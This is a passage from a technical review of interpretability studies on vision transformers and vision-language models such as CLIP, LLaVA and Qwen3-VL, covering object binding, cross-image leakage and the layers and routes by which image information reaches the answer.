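The structure of a transformer may explain this. Each layer adds to a representation instead of replacing it, so a judgment can remain at the objects' positions after the network has copied it elsewhere, and editing the old copy then no longer affects the model's answer. Lepori and colleagues suggest that processing may have moved to background patches, because nearly all attention from the objects goes there after layer 6. The evidence is indirect, because attention from an object to the background brings information into the object, not out of it.

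The experiment shows that this edit controls the answer at layer 5 and hardly affects it later. The edit may have failed in later layers because they use a different direction from the one the probe found, or because the added vector was too small to matter.

### Which networks have the two stages

Pretraining makes a large difference. In the table, "none" means the network started from random weights. ImageNet means training to classify labelled images, DINO is an earlier method of learning from images alone, and MAE means training to fill in hidden patches. The last column shows accuracy on 1,024 photorealistic images of 3D objects, without further training on such images.

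| Pretraining | Images (millions) | Two stages | Simpler task | Harder task | Photorealistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 | Yes | 99.3% | 98.3% | 93.9% |
| DINOv2 | 142 | Yes | 99.5% | 98.2% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet | 14.2 | Loosely | 97.5% | 89.3% | 53.0% |
| DINO | 1.28 | No | 95.6% | 87.7% | 50.9% |
| MAE | 1.28 | No | 98.0% | 93.4% | 52.4% |
| None | – | No | 80.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |

DINO and MAE mix attention within and between objects throughout the network, yet MAE does better than the ImageNet model on both tasks. A model can therefore be highly accurate on familiar kinds of images without two clearly separate stages. The two stages also do not guarantee success on new kinds of images, since DINOv2 showed a similar order of attention on the photorealistic images but scored at chance. Lepori and colleagues suspect that the amount of pretraining data matters more than the training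 method, but the two vary together in this set of models.

They also tried to induce the stages in networks trained from scratch, by adding one or both of two terms to the training loss. The disentanglement loss rewards the network for storing shape in one half of the representation at layer 3 and colour in the other. The pipeline loss rewards attention within objects in layers 3 to 5, between paired objects in layers 6 and 7, and, for the harder task, between pairs in layers 8 and 9. The training images contained only 32 of the 256 combinations of shape and colour, so the other 224 could be used as a further test.

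| Task | Added loss | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler | None | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Simpler | Disentanglement | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| Simpler | Pipeline | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Harder | None | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Harder | Disentanglement | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Harder | Pipeline | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Harder | Both | 94.1% | 77.4% |

Either loss was enough for the simpler task, but the harder one required both. A breakdown of the pipeline loss narrows this down. With the disentanglement loss and only the reward for attention between paired objects, the network still reached 85.6% on the harder task. Without either of these two ingredients, it stayed near chance in almost every variant. The rewards for attention within objects and between pairs helped less. (The breakdown gives 91.4% instead of 94.1% for the full combination.)

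All the interventions used images in which each object fits within one patch or a block of four. Because of this alignment, the researchers know which positions to alter, and the network needs much less processing to identify which patches belong together. In ordinary photos, objects cross patch borders, overlap and vary in size. Lepori and colleagues report accuracy and attention patterns for the photorealistic images, but they do not report swapping shapes or colours in them.

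*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) used a probe trained on real-world images to test whether DINOv2 represents that two patches belong to the same object. One test image contained two identical red cars, a red car of another brand and a red boat. Early layers grouped patches by surface features such as colour, middle layers by individual object, and higher layers by type of object. A small set of directions was enough to separate the individual objects, even the identical cars. This supports the idea that a perceptual stage also exists outside synthetic images, although a single constructed scene can only illustrate it. The test also covered only how patches are grouped into objects, not how the objects are compared.

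### Matching a pattern instead of an object

The closest later test, in *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026), uses vision-language models. Each model was given two sample images that shared a pattern, such as small-large-small, and a nonsense name for the pattern. It then chose which of two other images should get the same name. One showed the same pattern with new objects, and the other showed objects from the samples in a different pattern. When answering directly, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always chose the image with the same pattern, while GPT-5.4-mini chose it only 32% of the time.

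Minegishi and colleagues measured how similar the four images' representations were at each layer of open models. In the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, the samples were closer to the image with the same objects in earlier layers, and to the one with the same pattern in later ones. The switch came about 45% of the way through the smaller model and 30% of the way through the larger one. The 0.8-billion-parameter version never switched, and it chose at chance level. The switch from objects to pattern resembles the order that Lepori and colleagues found, but similarity between two representations shows only that both encode the pattern, not that the network has compared them.

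Patching provides more direct evidence. In Gemma-4-26B, Minegishi and colleagues copied the output of single attention heads between two versions of a question in which the candidates had swapped places. Only a few heads had much effect. Setting the three heads that most strongly favoured the pattern to zero reduced how often the model chose the pattern from 100% to 50%, across 60 judgements. When the altered model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it chose the pattern 100% of the time again, so it did not need these heads when it reasoned in writing.

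However, the heads may not be where the comparison happens. The two versions of the question also differ in whether A or B is the matching image, so a head that only passes on the chosen letter would have the same effect. This is plausible for Gemma-4-26B, whose strongest head is in layer 28 of 30. In five other models, the strongest heads were between 51% and 87% of the way through the layers. Removing the three heads hurt Gemma-4-26B's performance on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles with no answer letters, more than removing three random heads did. But the random heads came from any layer, and late heads may matter more for producing output.

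### Comparing regions across two images

Many vision-language models encode each image in a prompt separately, so they can compare images only in the language model. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, verified this for Qwen3-VL-8B by showing that altering the first image did not change the encoder's output for the second. Zhang marked a point or shape in the first image and asked which of four candidates in the second corresponded to it, so guessing would score 25%. The tasks used exact copies of abstract shapes, the same scene from a different view, and corresponding parts of different objects, such as the same ear on two cats.

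Zhang looked for attention heads that carry information from the matching region of the first image to the candidates, and selected 32 in Qwen3-VL-8B. Blocking these heads' attention to the first image pushed the model's internal states outside their normal range on about half the copied-shape items, which makes a drop in accuracy hard to interpret. Zhang therefore also spread the heads' attention evenly over the first image, keeping the total constant. Accuracy fell from 41.2% to 24.0%, about chance, on copied shapes and from 76.2% to 44.0% on views of the same scene. The same kinds of intervention on control heads lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 points. For parts of different objects, intervening on the 32 heads made little difference.

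The copied shapes are a second case of information that can be read from the model but has no measurable effect on its answer. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% of these questions correctly, while a probe at the position where it produces the answer reached 64%. Removing the part of the representation that the probe used, or making it two or four times larger, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. This null result is not decisive, because even a strong push towards a different answer letter at the same place switched only 2.8% to 3.8% of the answers. In CLIP, Lepori and colleagues found an earlier layer where changing the verdict did change the answer. Zhang shows that the comparison heads matter, but the path from them to the answer remains unknown.

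For parts of different objects, the problem seems to arise earlier. The image positions contained information about the match, but the comparison heads read it only weakly, and information from the marked point also reached the wrong candidates. Training only the weights that determine where the 32 heads attend raised accuracy from 43.0% to 71.2%. But training random heads in the same layers raised it to 67.7%, so the gain alone is weak evidence that these particular heads matter.

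Zhang got better evidence by training attention in all layers, then copying only the 32 heads' attention patterns for the second image into the original model. This recovered between 34.5% and 51.4% of the improvement, depending on the training run, while copying the patterns of random heads recovered almost none. A substantial part of the improvement therefore came through these heads, even though training could change attention in any layer.

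### Details that leak from one image to another

A model that uses information from two images at once can confuse them. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this on 500 pairs of images in *Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models*. For each target image, the model chose between the correct caption, the other image's caption and a merged caption. If the target shows yellow tulips and the other image shows red roses, the merged caption is "yellow tulips and red roses".

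With only the target image in the prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-3B favoured the correct caption. With both images, the merged caption became more likely, and the probabilities of all three options centred near one third. Two larger models showed the same problem to varying degrees. Guessing would also produce values near one third, so for the small model this result is clearer evidence of confusion than of merging. Individual examples give more specific evidence of merging. When Park and colleagues replaced blue irises in the second image with sunflowers, the model's wrong answer changed from tulips and irises to tulips and sunflowers.

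Park and colleagues attribute the leakage to attention that mixes the images' representations. As evidence, they report that the average representations of different images are more similar when the model processes the images together. But in these models, each position can draw only on earlier ones, so details of the second image can't enter the positions of the first. If the first image is the target, the confusion must arise later, for example when the answer position draws on both.

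Their remedy, FOCUS, requires no training. For N images, it runs the model N times, each time leaving one image clear and covering the others with noise, and once more with noise over all of them. It then combines the scores for the next word piece:

ℓ_final = Σ_i (ℓ_i − α ℓ_noise),

where ℓ_i contains the scores with image i clear, ℓ_noise contains those with no clear image, and α sets how much of the noise's own effect to subtract. The images keep their order in the prompt. Park and colleagues choose α and the strength of the noise separately for each model and benchmark. The runs can share one batch, so the delay is less than N + 1 times as long. With two images, the average time for Qwen3-VL-4B rose from 1.38 to 2.12 seconds.

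On Winoground, which tests whether a model can pick the image that fits a caption, FOCUS raised the image score of InternVL3-2B from 6.25 to 27.25 and that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 39.75 to 58.50. Tests that removed parts of the method are less informative because they may have used only 21 validation questions from another benchmark, Mantis-Eval. Accuracy was 76.19% with the full method, 71.43% without masking and 61.90% without the subtraction, which matches 16, 15 and 13 correct answers out of 21. Masking may therefore have changed the result by only one question.

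FOCUS can also make it harder to compare images. If the noise hides the other images completely, each term in the sum depends on only one image. This additive score can choose the image that better fits a caption, but it can't distinguish matching pairs of images from mismatched ones in a single step. Comparison could still be possible if the noise leaves the images partly visible or the model writes out intermediate steps. The results are consistent with this limit, since the average accuracy of the three larger models rose only from 30.09% to 30.47% on MuirBench, which covers a broader range of questions about several images.

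## LLaVA and its relatives: the layers at which text takes in the image

LLaVA is a family of open vision-language models, each made by attaching an image encoder to an existing language model. Researchers call these adapter models, after the small trained network that links the encoder to the language model. In LLaVA-1.5, CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into 576 vectors. A two-layer adapter maps each one to the size of a word vector, and the language model receives the resulting vectors, called image tokens, followed by the question.

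The image encoder never receives the question, so only the language model can combine the image with the question. The language model in the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 has 40 layers, and any of them could do this.

### What the order of the tokens rules out

LLaVA's language model uses causal attention, which means that each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. If the input is two image patches followed by the words "what colour", the position of "colour" can draw on all four positions, while the second patch can draw only on the two patches. Every word of the question can therefore draw on the whole image, but the question does not affect the representations at the image positions in any layer.

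This narrows the search, because only text positions can hold information from both the image and the question. The image positions therefore can't single out the objects a question asks about. The text positions have to do this through what they attend to, and each word can use only the words before it. In "Is the door red?", the position of "door" can draw on the picture but not on the word "red".

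Some adapter models follow a different rule. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) measured attention in both directions between image and text positions. In Qwen2-VL-2B, attention from image positions to text positions was zero, as causal attention requires. In PaliGemma-3B, attention was above zero in both directions, which suggests that information from the prompt can reach the image positions. If so, PaliGemma could also combine picture and text there.

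### Blocking the text's access to the image

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Yadav and colleagues used knockouts to find the layers at which LLaVA's text positions depend on the image. They took six types of question from GQA, with about 920 examples of each. Some are about one object ("What was used to make the door, wood or metal?"), and others are about how two objects are related or what they have in common. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly.

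They blocked attention in a window of nine neighbouring layers, moved the window through the network, and measured the change in the probability of the model's original answer:

change = 100 · (p_blocked − p_original) / p_original.

A fall from 0.80 to 0.32, for example, is a change of −60%. A window of layers gives a stronger test than a single layer, because neighbouring layers could otherwise carry the same information. It is also less precise, because a loss recorded at layer 4 may come from any layer from 0 to 8.

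In LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking the question positions from reading the image lowered the answer's probability in two separate ranges of layers. The drop averaged around 60% at about layers 0 to 4. Near layer 10, it averaged around 21% for four types of question and was smaller for the two types that require a comparison or logical inference across objects. Zhang and colleagues then blocked the final position, where the model produces its answer, from reading the question. This lowered the probability by up to about 30%, mainly in the middle layers, although their abstract places this step in the "higher layers". Blocking the final position from reading the image directly had little effect.

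Zhang and colleagues used GQA's boxes around objects to find out what the question positions take from the image. They blocked either the patches containing objects named in the question or all the other patches. Blocking the other patches caused most of the first loss, and blocking the named objects caused most of the second. They conclude that the question positions first take in general information about the whole picture and then information about the relevant objects.

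The "other" patches usually cover more of the picture, which could by itself make the first loss larger. But the two sets of patches stay the same at every depth, so their sizes can't explain why the named objects matter more in the second stage. The evidence that the first stage carries general information is weaker. CLIP's encoder has already mixed information between patches, so a patch of wall may also hold information about the door beside it.

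The logit lens shows a similar order. At the final position, the probability of the right answer in lowercase rose from near zero to between about 20% and 70% around the middle layers. In later layers, the capitalised form of the word replaced the lowercase one. The right word therefore becomes more probable soon after the question positions have taken in the image, and many of the remaining layers deal with the word's form.

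### Longer answers and other models

Most answers in that experiment were single words. In *FG-TRACER*, Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026) extended the test to captions and written reasoning. The probability of a long answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes compound. If blocking lowers each token's probability by 5%, the probability of a 125-token answer falls by 99.84%. They therefore took the L-th root of the product, where L is the number of tokens, before measuring the change. In this example, the measured change is then −5% for an answer of any length.

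They tested three models on captioning, questions about charts and questions about text in photos, again with nine-layer windows and only correct answers. LLaVA-1.5-13B showed the same two early stages as before. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the text positions took in the image in a single stage in the middle layers. Llama 3.2-Vision-11B also did so in a single stage, but starting at its first cross-attention layers. These extra layers, placed at fixed intervals, are the only ones where text positions can receive information directly from the image encoder's output.

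The nine-layer window is coarser for Qwen2.5-VL-7B because it covers about a third of the model's 28 layers, instead of less than a quarter of the network, so two stages close together could appear as one. But the window does not explain why the exchange starts so much later than in LLaVA.

The task mainly changed how much the models depended on the image. Blocking the text's access to the image had the strongest effect on questions about text in photos, where fine visual detail matters. For the charts, Saporita and colleagues also gave the models their own written reasoning and measured only the final answer. Blocking then had very little effect in Llama and Qwen, because the reasoning already contained the information needed for the answer.

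Two words in LLaVA's captions show why a small loss after a knockout is weak evidence. Blocking lowered the probability of "another" by 70% but that of "food" by only 1%. Food is usually visible in such pictures, but the word tends to follow "a plate of" or "a bowl of", so the model can predict it without the image.

### Skipping layers as well as blocking attention

During a knockout, the image positions can still process the picture among themselves. Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, added a second intervention that removes this processing too. They copied the image representations unchanged from one layer to a later one and blocked the text from reading the image in between. If this second intervention does more damage than the knockout alone, the processing at the image positions in those layers must have been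 useful.

They measured average performance on six benchmarks, on a scale where 1 is the intact model and 0 is the model with no image in any layer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, both interventions reduced performance over the same range of layers, so the image positions seem to process the picture in the same layers where the text positions take in information from it. In LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, a newer relative with 36 layers, blocking the text's access to the image in layers 6 to 12 had no effect on performance, but skipping those layers greatly reduced it. The image positions evidently require processing in these layers, although the text positions do not yet need information from the image.

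Skipping five consecutive layers hurt performance most around layer 8 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 12 of 32 in InternVL2-8B and layer 16 of 36 in OneVision-4B. Skipping five layers at the beginning or end of each network did little harm. But with text-only inputs, skipping just a few early layers made performance collapse. Palacios and colleagues suggest that early layers assemble word pieces into words and phrases, a step that image tokens don't need.

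All three models kept over 90% of their performance when the image tokens skipped the first six layers. On GQA, LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 61.9% with the image and 39.1% without it, so keeping 90% of that difference would mean a score of about 59.6%. This result is hard to reconcile with the 60% loss that Zhang and colleagues found in LLaVA's earliest layers.

Part of the gap may come from what the two groups measured. If the probability of the correct answer, "wood", falls from 0.90 to 0.36 and "metal" rises to 0.30, that is a 60% drop, but the model still answers "wood". Model size may also matter, since Zhang and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA drew less on the other patches in the first stage than the 13-billion-parameter one. On either explanation, the early exchange affects how strongly the model favours its answer, but later layers can largely make up for its absence.

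Palacios and colleagues also tested whether the middle layers are the ones that have to adapt to images. They repeated the second phase of training, in which the language model learns to follow instructions about pictures, but changed only some of its layers. Training only layers 6 to 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B gave 98.9% of the performance of full training, while training only the other layers gave 93.7%. For OneVision-4B, layers 8 to 25 gave 100.4% and the rest gave 98.0%. Training the middle layers clearly works better, but the differences are modest. The experiment shows where training helps most, but the trained model may combine its inputs elsewhere, because the untrained layers still run.

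### Attention weights and changes in representation

Shanbhag and colleagues place the exchange much later than the others do. They conclude that PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers, processes text first and brings in the image only in its final layers. Their evidence is mainly attention weights and how much the representations change between layers, measured on samples of 100 to 200 images.

At the final position, the average attention weight on a text token was between 0.0047 and 0.0061. The average on an image token stayed below 0.001 for most of the network and peaked at 0.0013 in layer 16. These averages understate the image's share of attention, because Shanbhag and colleagues count 1,024 image tokens per picture. An average of 0.0005 per image token would add up to about half of all the attention. The peak of 0.0013 would add up to 1.33, but attention weights sum to 1. The reported average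 and the token count therefore can't both be right for the same measurement.

The image representations changed little from one layer to the next until about layer 11, then somewhat more. These changes don't show when the text used the image, since LLaVA's text positions could read the image positions in layer 2, for example, without altering them.

Patching gives stronger evidence, but it doesn't point clearly to the final layers. Shanbhag and colleagues copied the representations from layers 2 to 4 into layers 15 to 17 and measured the change in the model's output with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Copying at the image positions gave a divergence of 0.20, against 34.23 at the text positions, which include the one that produces the answer. The small effect at the image positions means that late layers either can use the early image representations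 just as well or hardly use the image positions at all. Copying the early image representations into the middle layers instead gave a divergence of 0.89, so the middle layers were more sensitive than the final ones to changes in the image representations.

They also disabled the attention heads that gave the image the most weight. A second model judged 83% of the original captions accurate. This fell to 81% with five heads disabled, 78% with ten and 66% with twenty. For question answering, the figures were 68% originally, 72% with five or ten heads disabled and 68% with twenty. The heads appear to matter for captions, but there is no sign that the model needed them to answer questions. With samples of this size, a change of four points could be due to chance.

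Palacios and colleagues used representations in a different way. They gave a model the same question with either a picture or a caption describing it, and compared the representations at the final position. For each example, they found its nearest neighbour among the picture versions and looked up how close the same neighbour was among the caption versions, with rank 1 for the closest. Their measure, called information imbalance, is

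Δ = (2/N²) Σ_i r_i,

where N is the number of examples and r_i is the neighbour's rank for example i. If the two sets of representations are unrelated, the average rank is about N/2 and Δ is about 1. If every example keeps its nearest neighbour, Δ is close to 0.

After training on images, the two versions matched best in layers 6 to 13 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, 8 to 13 of InternVL2-8B and 16 to 22 of OneVision-4B. These ranges are close to the layers where skipping did the most damage. A close match is not evidence of a comparison. It also doesn't show when the image tokens themselves come to resemble text, which other work places in the middle-to-late layers.

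### Information estimates, layer by layer

*How Vision Becomes Language* splits information about the answer into redundant, unique and synergistic parts at every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, using the same six types of GQA question as Zhang and colleagues. At each layer, the method averages the representations over all image positions and, separately, over all question positions. It then reduces the averages to fewer dimensions, transforms them to be approximately normally distributed, and calculates how much each reveals about the answer.

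In LLaVA-1.5-7B, vision-unique information was highest at layers 0 to 1 and then declined. Language-unique information began to rise steeply at about layer 19 of 32 and made up about 82% of the total at the end. The pattern in LLaVA-1.6-7B was almost the same, with the rise starting at about layer 18. The paper concludes that LLaVA translates visual evidence into language instead of keeping the two together.

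Here, "language-unique" refers to information at the question positions, not in the words of the question. In the coin-flip example of a photo and a caption that may or may not match, the one bit of information about the answer starts as pure synergy. If an early layer writes the answer into a text position, that position alone is enough to determine it. The bit then counts as language-unique and synergy is zero, even though the model has compared the two inputs. Low synergy in late layers is therefore no evidence against an earlier comparison. Xiu and colleagues found that synergy rises in later layers, but they instead measured how the model's prediction depends on its two original inputs.

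The abstract puts synergy below 2%, but the paper's figures for the last layer range from about 2.5% to 11%. The totals are also hard to interpret because they average about 22 bits, while a choice between two equally likely answers carries only one bit. The paper describes its target both as a discrete label and as the model's numerical score for the right answer, and the one-bit limit would not apply to a score. It advises caution about absolute values and relies on the pattern across layers.

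A knockout experiment raises a further doubt about the translation account. It blocked the question positions in LLaVA-1.6-7B from reading the image in all 32 layers. If the language-unique information came mostly from the image, it should have fallen sharply. Instead, it rose from 21.48 to 23.14 bits for questions about spatial relations, and it didn't fall by more than 3.4% for any of the six question types. *How Vision Becomes Language* interprets the rise as compensation by the later layers. But question positions with no access to the image can't contain evidence translated from it, so much of the estimate must reflect something else, such as regularities in the questions.

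### Why the depths differ

The table gives each result as a fraction of the network's depth, that is, the layer number divided by the number of layers.

| Source | Model | Measure | Layers | Fraction of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Loss of answer probability when the question can't read the image | 0–4, then about 10 | 0–0.10, then 0.25 |
| Saporita and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Same, for all text positions before the last | Middle | Middle |
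| Palacios and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Largest loss of performance when image tokens skip five layers | About 8 | 0.25 |
| Palacios and colleagues | InternVL2-8B | Same | About 12 | 0.38 |
| Palacios and colleagues | OneVision-4B | Same | About 16 | 0.44 |
| Palacios and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Best match between picture and caption versions | 6–13 | 0.19–0.41 |
| *How Vision Becomes Language* | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Start of the steep rise in language-unique information | About 19 | 0.59 |
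| Shanbhag and colleagues | PaliGemma-3B | Highest attention weight on the image | 16 | 0.89 |

The three rows for LLaVA-1.5-7B range from 0.19 to 0.59. Because the model is the same, most of this spread must come from the measures and the questions used. Skipping layers shows when the model depends on the image positions. Matching pictures with captions shows when the two lead to similar representations. The information estimate shows where the answer can be read off, which can be long after the image has reached the text.

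Attention weights can differ from all of these. A model might copy the decisive detail from the image in layer 5 with a small weight, then give the image a large weight in layer 16 without using the information. Its attention to the image would peak in layer 16, but knocking out that attention would hurt performance at layer 5.

Other differences come from the models themselves. Using one procedure on three models, Palacios and colleagues got depths from 0.25 to 0.44. Saporita and colleagues, also using a single procedure, found that the exchange starts much later in Qwen2.5-VL than in LLaVA. The cause is unclear because the models differ in several ways at once. LLaVA-1.5 learned to follow instructions about images from 665,000 examples, with its image encoder fixed. Training OneVision used 22 million examples and updated the encoder too, after an earlier phase with 85 million image-text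 pairs. OneVision also has a different language model and encoder.

It is unclear whether PaliGemma's late result comes from the model or the measures, since both differ from the rest. Moving a knockout window through PaliGemma's layers would help settle this. The test would have to block attention in both directions between the image and the prompt, because the image positions may be able to attend to the prompt.

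### From combination to comparison

All these studies show where models combine information, but not where they compare it. When blocking the image lowers the probability of "wood", the answer depended on information from the picture, but the model may only have copied information about the door's material to a text position.

The second stage in LLaVA comes closest to a comparison. An attention head could read the patches that show the door by matching the word "door" with them. But a head that always reads the most prominent objects would produce the same loss if the questions are usually about prominent objects. We could distinguish the two by changing the question while keeping the picture. If the head matches words with patches, a question about the lamp should make the lamp's patches matter instead of the door's.

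To find where a model represents whether the picture fits the words, researchers need four inputs: a dog photo and a cat photo, each paired with the questions "Is this a dog?" and "Is this a cat?". At each layer and text position, they could look for a direction that separates the two matching pairs from the two mismatched ones. They could then add that direction to a run with a photo of a horse and the question "Is this a bird?". If the position represents matches in general, the answer should change from "no" to "yes", while a probe at the same position should still identify "horse" for the photo and "bird" for the question. The first layer where this works would be the earliest point at which the result of the comparison is available. Researchers could then knock out connections in earlier layers to find which ones produced that result.

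## Qwen3-VL, Chameleon and Emu3: the route from image to answer

In LLaVA, information about the image can reach the answer by two routes. In the direct route, the final position gets it straight from the image tokens. In the text-mediated route, the question tokens take it in first, and the final position gets it from them.

The route affects where a comparison could happen. The image tokens can't draw on the question, so on the direct route the final position has to relate the picture to the question. On the text-mediated route, the question positions can do this earlier.

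Salazar and colleagues tested which route models use to get from image to answer. Their main results are for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba. They repeated the main experiments on InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-1.5.

### One question, two images

In the experiments' three tasks, the model identifies an object (recognition), locates it in the picture (localization), or gives its position relative to another object (spatial relations). Each task has 400 synthetic images of coloured shapes, as well as photos from COCO and other collections. In the synthetic images for recognition and localization, a single shape appears at the top, bottom, left or right. For spatial relations, there is a second shape in the centre, and the model has to give the outer shape's position relative to it.

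Salazar and colleagues paired each image with another that requires a different answer to the same question. In the recognition task, they paired a red circle on the left with a red square on the left. In the localization task, they paired it with a red circle somewhere else. For photos, the localization pairs are mirror images, which swap left and right, and the recognition pairs show different objects for a question such as "What is the person holding?"

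They then used patching to create a conflict between the image tokens and the question tokens. While the model processed the first image, they replaced the question tokens' states at every layer with those from its run on the second image. The image tokens then carried information about the first image and the question tokens about the second, and the final position had access to both. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL's answer matched the question tokens.

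| Task | Synthetic images | Photos |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 0% | 3.3% |
| Spatial relations | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Localization | 0% | 89.9% |

In the remaining cases, the answer matched the image tokens. The figure for recognition in photos comes from only 61 pairs, but the other photo results come from 959 and 1,770.

Patching one layer at a time showed which tokens the answer depended on at each layer. For recognition, replacing the image tokens changed the answer even deep in the network, while replacing the question tokens had no effect at any layer. For spatial relations, the answer depended first on the image tokens, then on the question tokens and finally on the last position. Once the information had reached the question tokens, replacing the image tokens no longer changed the answer.

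The 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL used the same main route in all six cases, and InternVL3.5-4B showed a similar pattern. The one difference in LLaVA-1.5-7B was that it used the text-mediated route for localization in synthetic images too.

### What determines the route

Spatial relations may go through the text because they seem to require comparing two positions, although the synthetic version doesn't. Its second shape is always in the centre, so the outer shape's position in the picture already gives the answer, just as in localization. Even so, the answers followed the question tokens in 98% of cases for spatial relations and never for localization.

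The two tasks differ in how many shapes the picture contains. When there are two, the model has to find the one that the question names. Photos usually contain several objects too, and Salazar and colleagues suggest that this is why localization switches to the text-mediated route in photos. The need to match a word with an object could therefore explain both results. Recognition in photos is a possible counterexample, because "What is the person holding?" also requires the model to pick out one object, although the question does not name it.

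The wording of the prompt can also change the route. In the main experiments, the prompt asked for a single word. When it also listed the permitted answers, such as "circle" and "square", recognition shifted towards the text-mediated route, and replacing the question tokens in the middle layers changed many answers. Accuracy on synthetic images was 100% with both prompts, so the list had not made the task harder. Listing the answers did not change the main route for the other two tasks, and neither did rephrasing the questions.

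One possible reason is that the model can check each listed answer at that answer's position in the text. At the word "circle", for example, it can read the image and record whether it shows a circle. The patching experiment is consistent with this, but it shows only that the text positions hold information that affects the answer, not that each listed word's position holds the result of a separate check.

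### Backup routes

The conflict experiment shows which source determines the answer when the two disagree, but the other source may still contain the right information. To test this, Salazar and colleagues replaced the picture with random noise, so that the image tokens no longer supplied a competing answer, and gave the question tokens the states they had when the model processed the real picture.

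Qwen3-VL had 100% accuracy on all three synthetic tasks. On photos, its accuracy was 81.9% for recognition, 94.9% for spatial relations and 95.8% for localization. With a black image instead of noise, recognition accuracy rose to 91.7%. The question tokens therefore contain the object's identity, although the model normally answers recognition questions from the image tokens.

Accuracy for synthetic localization is based only on which of "top", "bottom", "left" and "right" the model considers most probable. Without this restriction, the model's first choice was "center" in 399 of the 400 patched runs, and the restoration score was only 0.08. Even with the intact image, its first choice was "center" 184 times. The question tokens contained enough information to rank the four positions correctly, but not enough to make the model answer with the right one.

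Salazar and colleagues also used knockouts, blocking one kind of connection at all layers. The table shows the change in Qwen3-VL's accuracy in percentage points.

| Task | Final position can't read image | Question can't read image | Final position can't read question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Spatial relations, synthetic | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Localization, synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
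| Recognition, photos | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Spatial relations, photos | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Localization, photos | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

The conflict experiment shows that Qwen3-VL's recognition answers normally follow the image tokens. When the knockout cuts this direct route, the model can get the same information by a backup route, so the first column alone makes it look as if the model doesn't use the direct route for any of these tasks. A knockout shows what a model can do without a connection, which may differ from what it does when the connection is intact.

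Earlier work on text-only language models found backup circuits, but they made up for only part of the damage. In Qwen3-VL, the compensation is almost complete.

The same problem affects the other columns. In synthetic spatial relations, the answer normally follows the question tokens, yet blocking their access to the image lowered the score by only 10.5 points. Blocking the final position from attending to the question had an even smaller effect. Special tokens, such as the markers for the end of the image or the end of the user's turn, may be part of the explanation. Salazar and colleagues neither blocked nor patched these. A marker near the end of the prompt can attend to both the image and the question, and the final position can attend to the marker.

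This also leaves some doubt about the backup route for recognition. The noise experiment shows that the question tokens hold enough information, but a special token might have carried it during the knockout. Knockouts that cut off the final position along with the question tokens, the special tokens, or both could distinguish these possibilities.

Patching can miss something too. The patching results indicate that LLaVA-1.5-7B also uses the direct route for recognition. But when Salazar and colleagues blocked its question tokens from reading the image, its accuracy on synthetic shapes fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as without an image. They don't explain this exception.

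Patching reveals only information that differs between the two images. LLaVA's question tokens might hold information that both runs share, such as the fact that the picture shows a single shape, and the model might need this at the final position to find the shape's identity in the image tokens. Patching in the question tokens from the other run would preserve this information, whereas a knockout would remove it. Alternatively, the knockout may have disrupted LLaVA's processing of the question.

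### Two knockout studies that disagreed

Two earlier studies of LLaVA-1.5 had reached different conclusions about the route from image to answer. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) asked the model 100 questions such as "What is on the bed?" and had it continue from "It is a". They blocked the final position from reading the object's image tokens and their immediate neighbours. When they did this at every layer, the model kept 67% of its original performance. They also tested ranges of about ten layers, and blocking layers 15 to 24 had the largest effect, leaving 82%. They concluded that the final position extracts information about the object directly from the image.

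Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that blocking the final position from reading the image had little effect and concluded that the information passes through the question.

The studies asked different kinds of questions, which explains much of this. Neo and colleagues asked the model to name an object without giving it any options. Zhang and colleagues used six question types, of which three list the possible answers, as in "wood or metal?", and others concern two objects. In the experiments by Salazar and colleagues, open recognition used the direct route, while spatial relations and recognition with listed answers relied more on the text. Their recognition test on photos used the questions from Neo and colleagues, although the main results are for a different model.

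Neither knockout shows how much LLaVA normally uses the direct route from image to answer, because a backup route can take over when that one is blocked. Zhang and colleagues measured only a small loss, but LLaVA may still normally read some answers directly from the image. The larger loss in the other study shows that the direct connection matters, but it may understate how much, because some of the 67% that survived may normally use the direct route and have switched to a backup. Inserting conflicting states, as Salazar and colleagues did, would show which source LLaVA follows on each set of questions.

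A third knockout study, *What's in the Image?* (2024), looked at longer outputs. In one experiment, the words the model generated were blocked from attending to the image, so visual information could reach them only through the prompt text. Salazar and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the text tokens hold enough information about the whole picture for the model to describe it. As with recognition in Qwen3-VL, that would not show that the model normally relies on those tokens for its descriptions.

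### A single token between image and text

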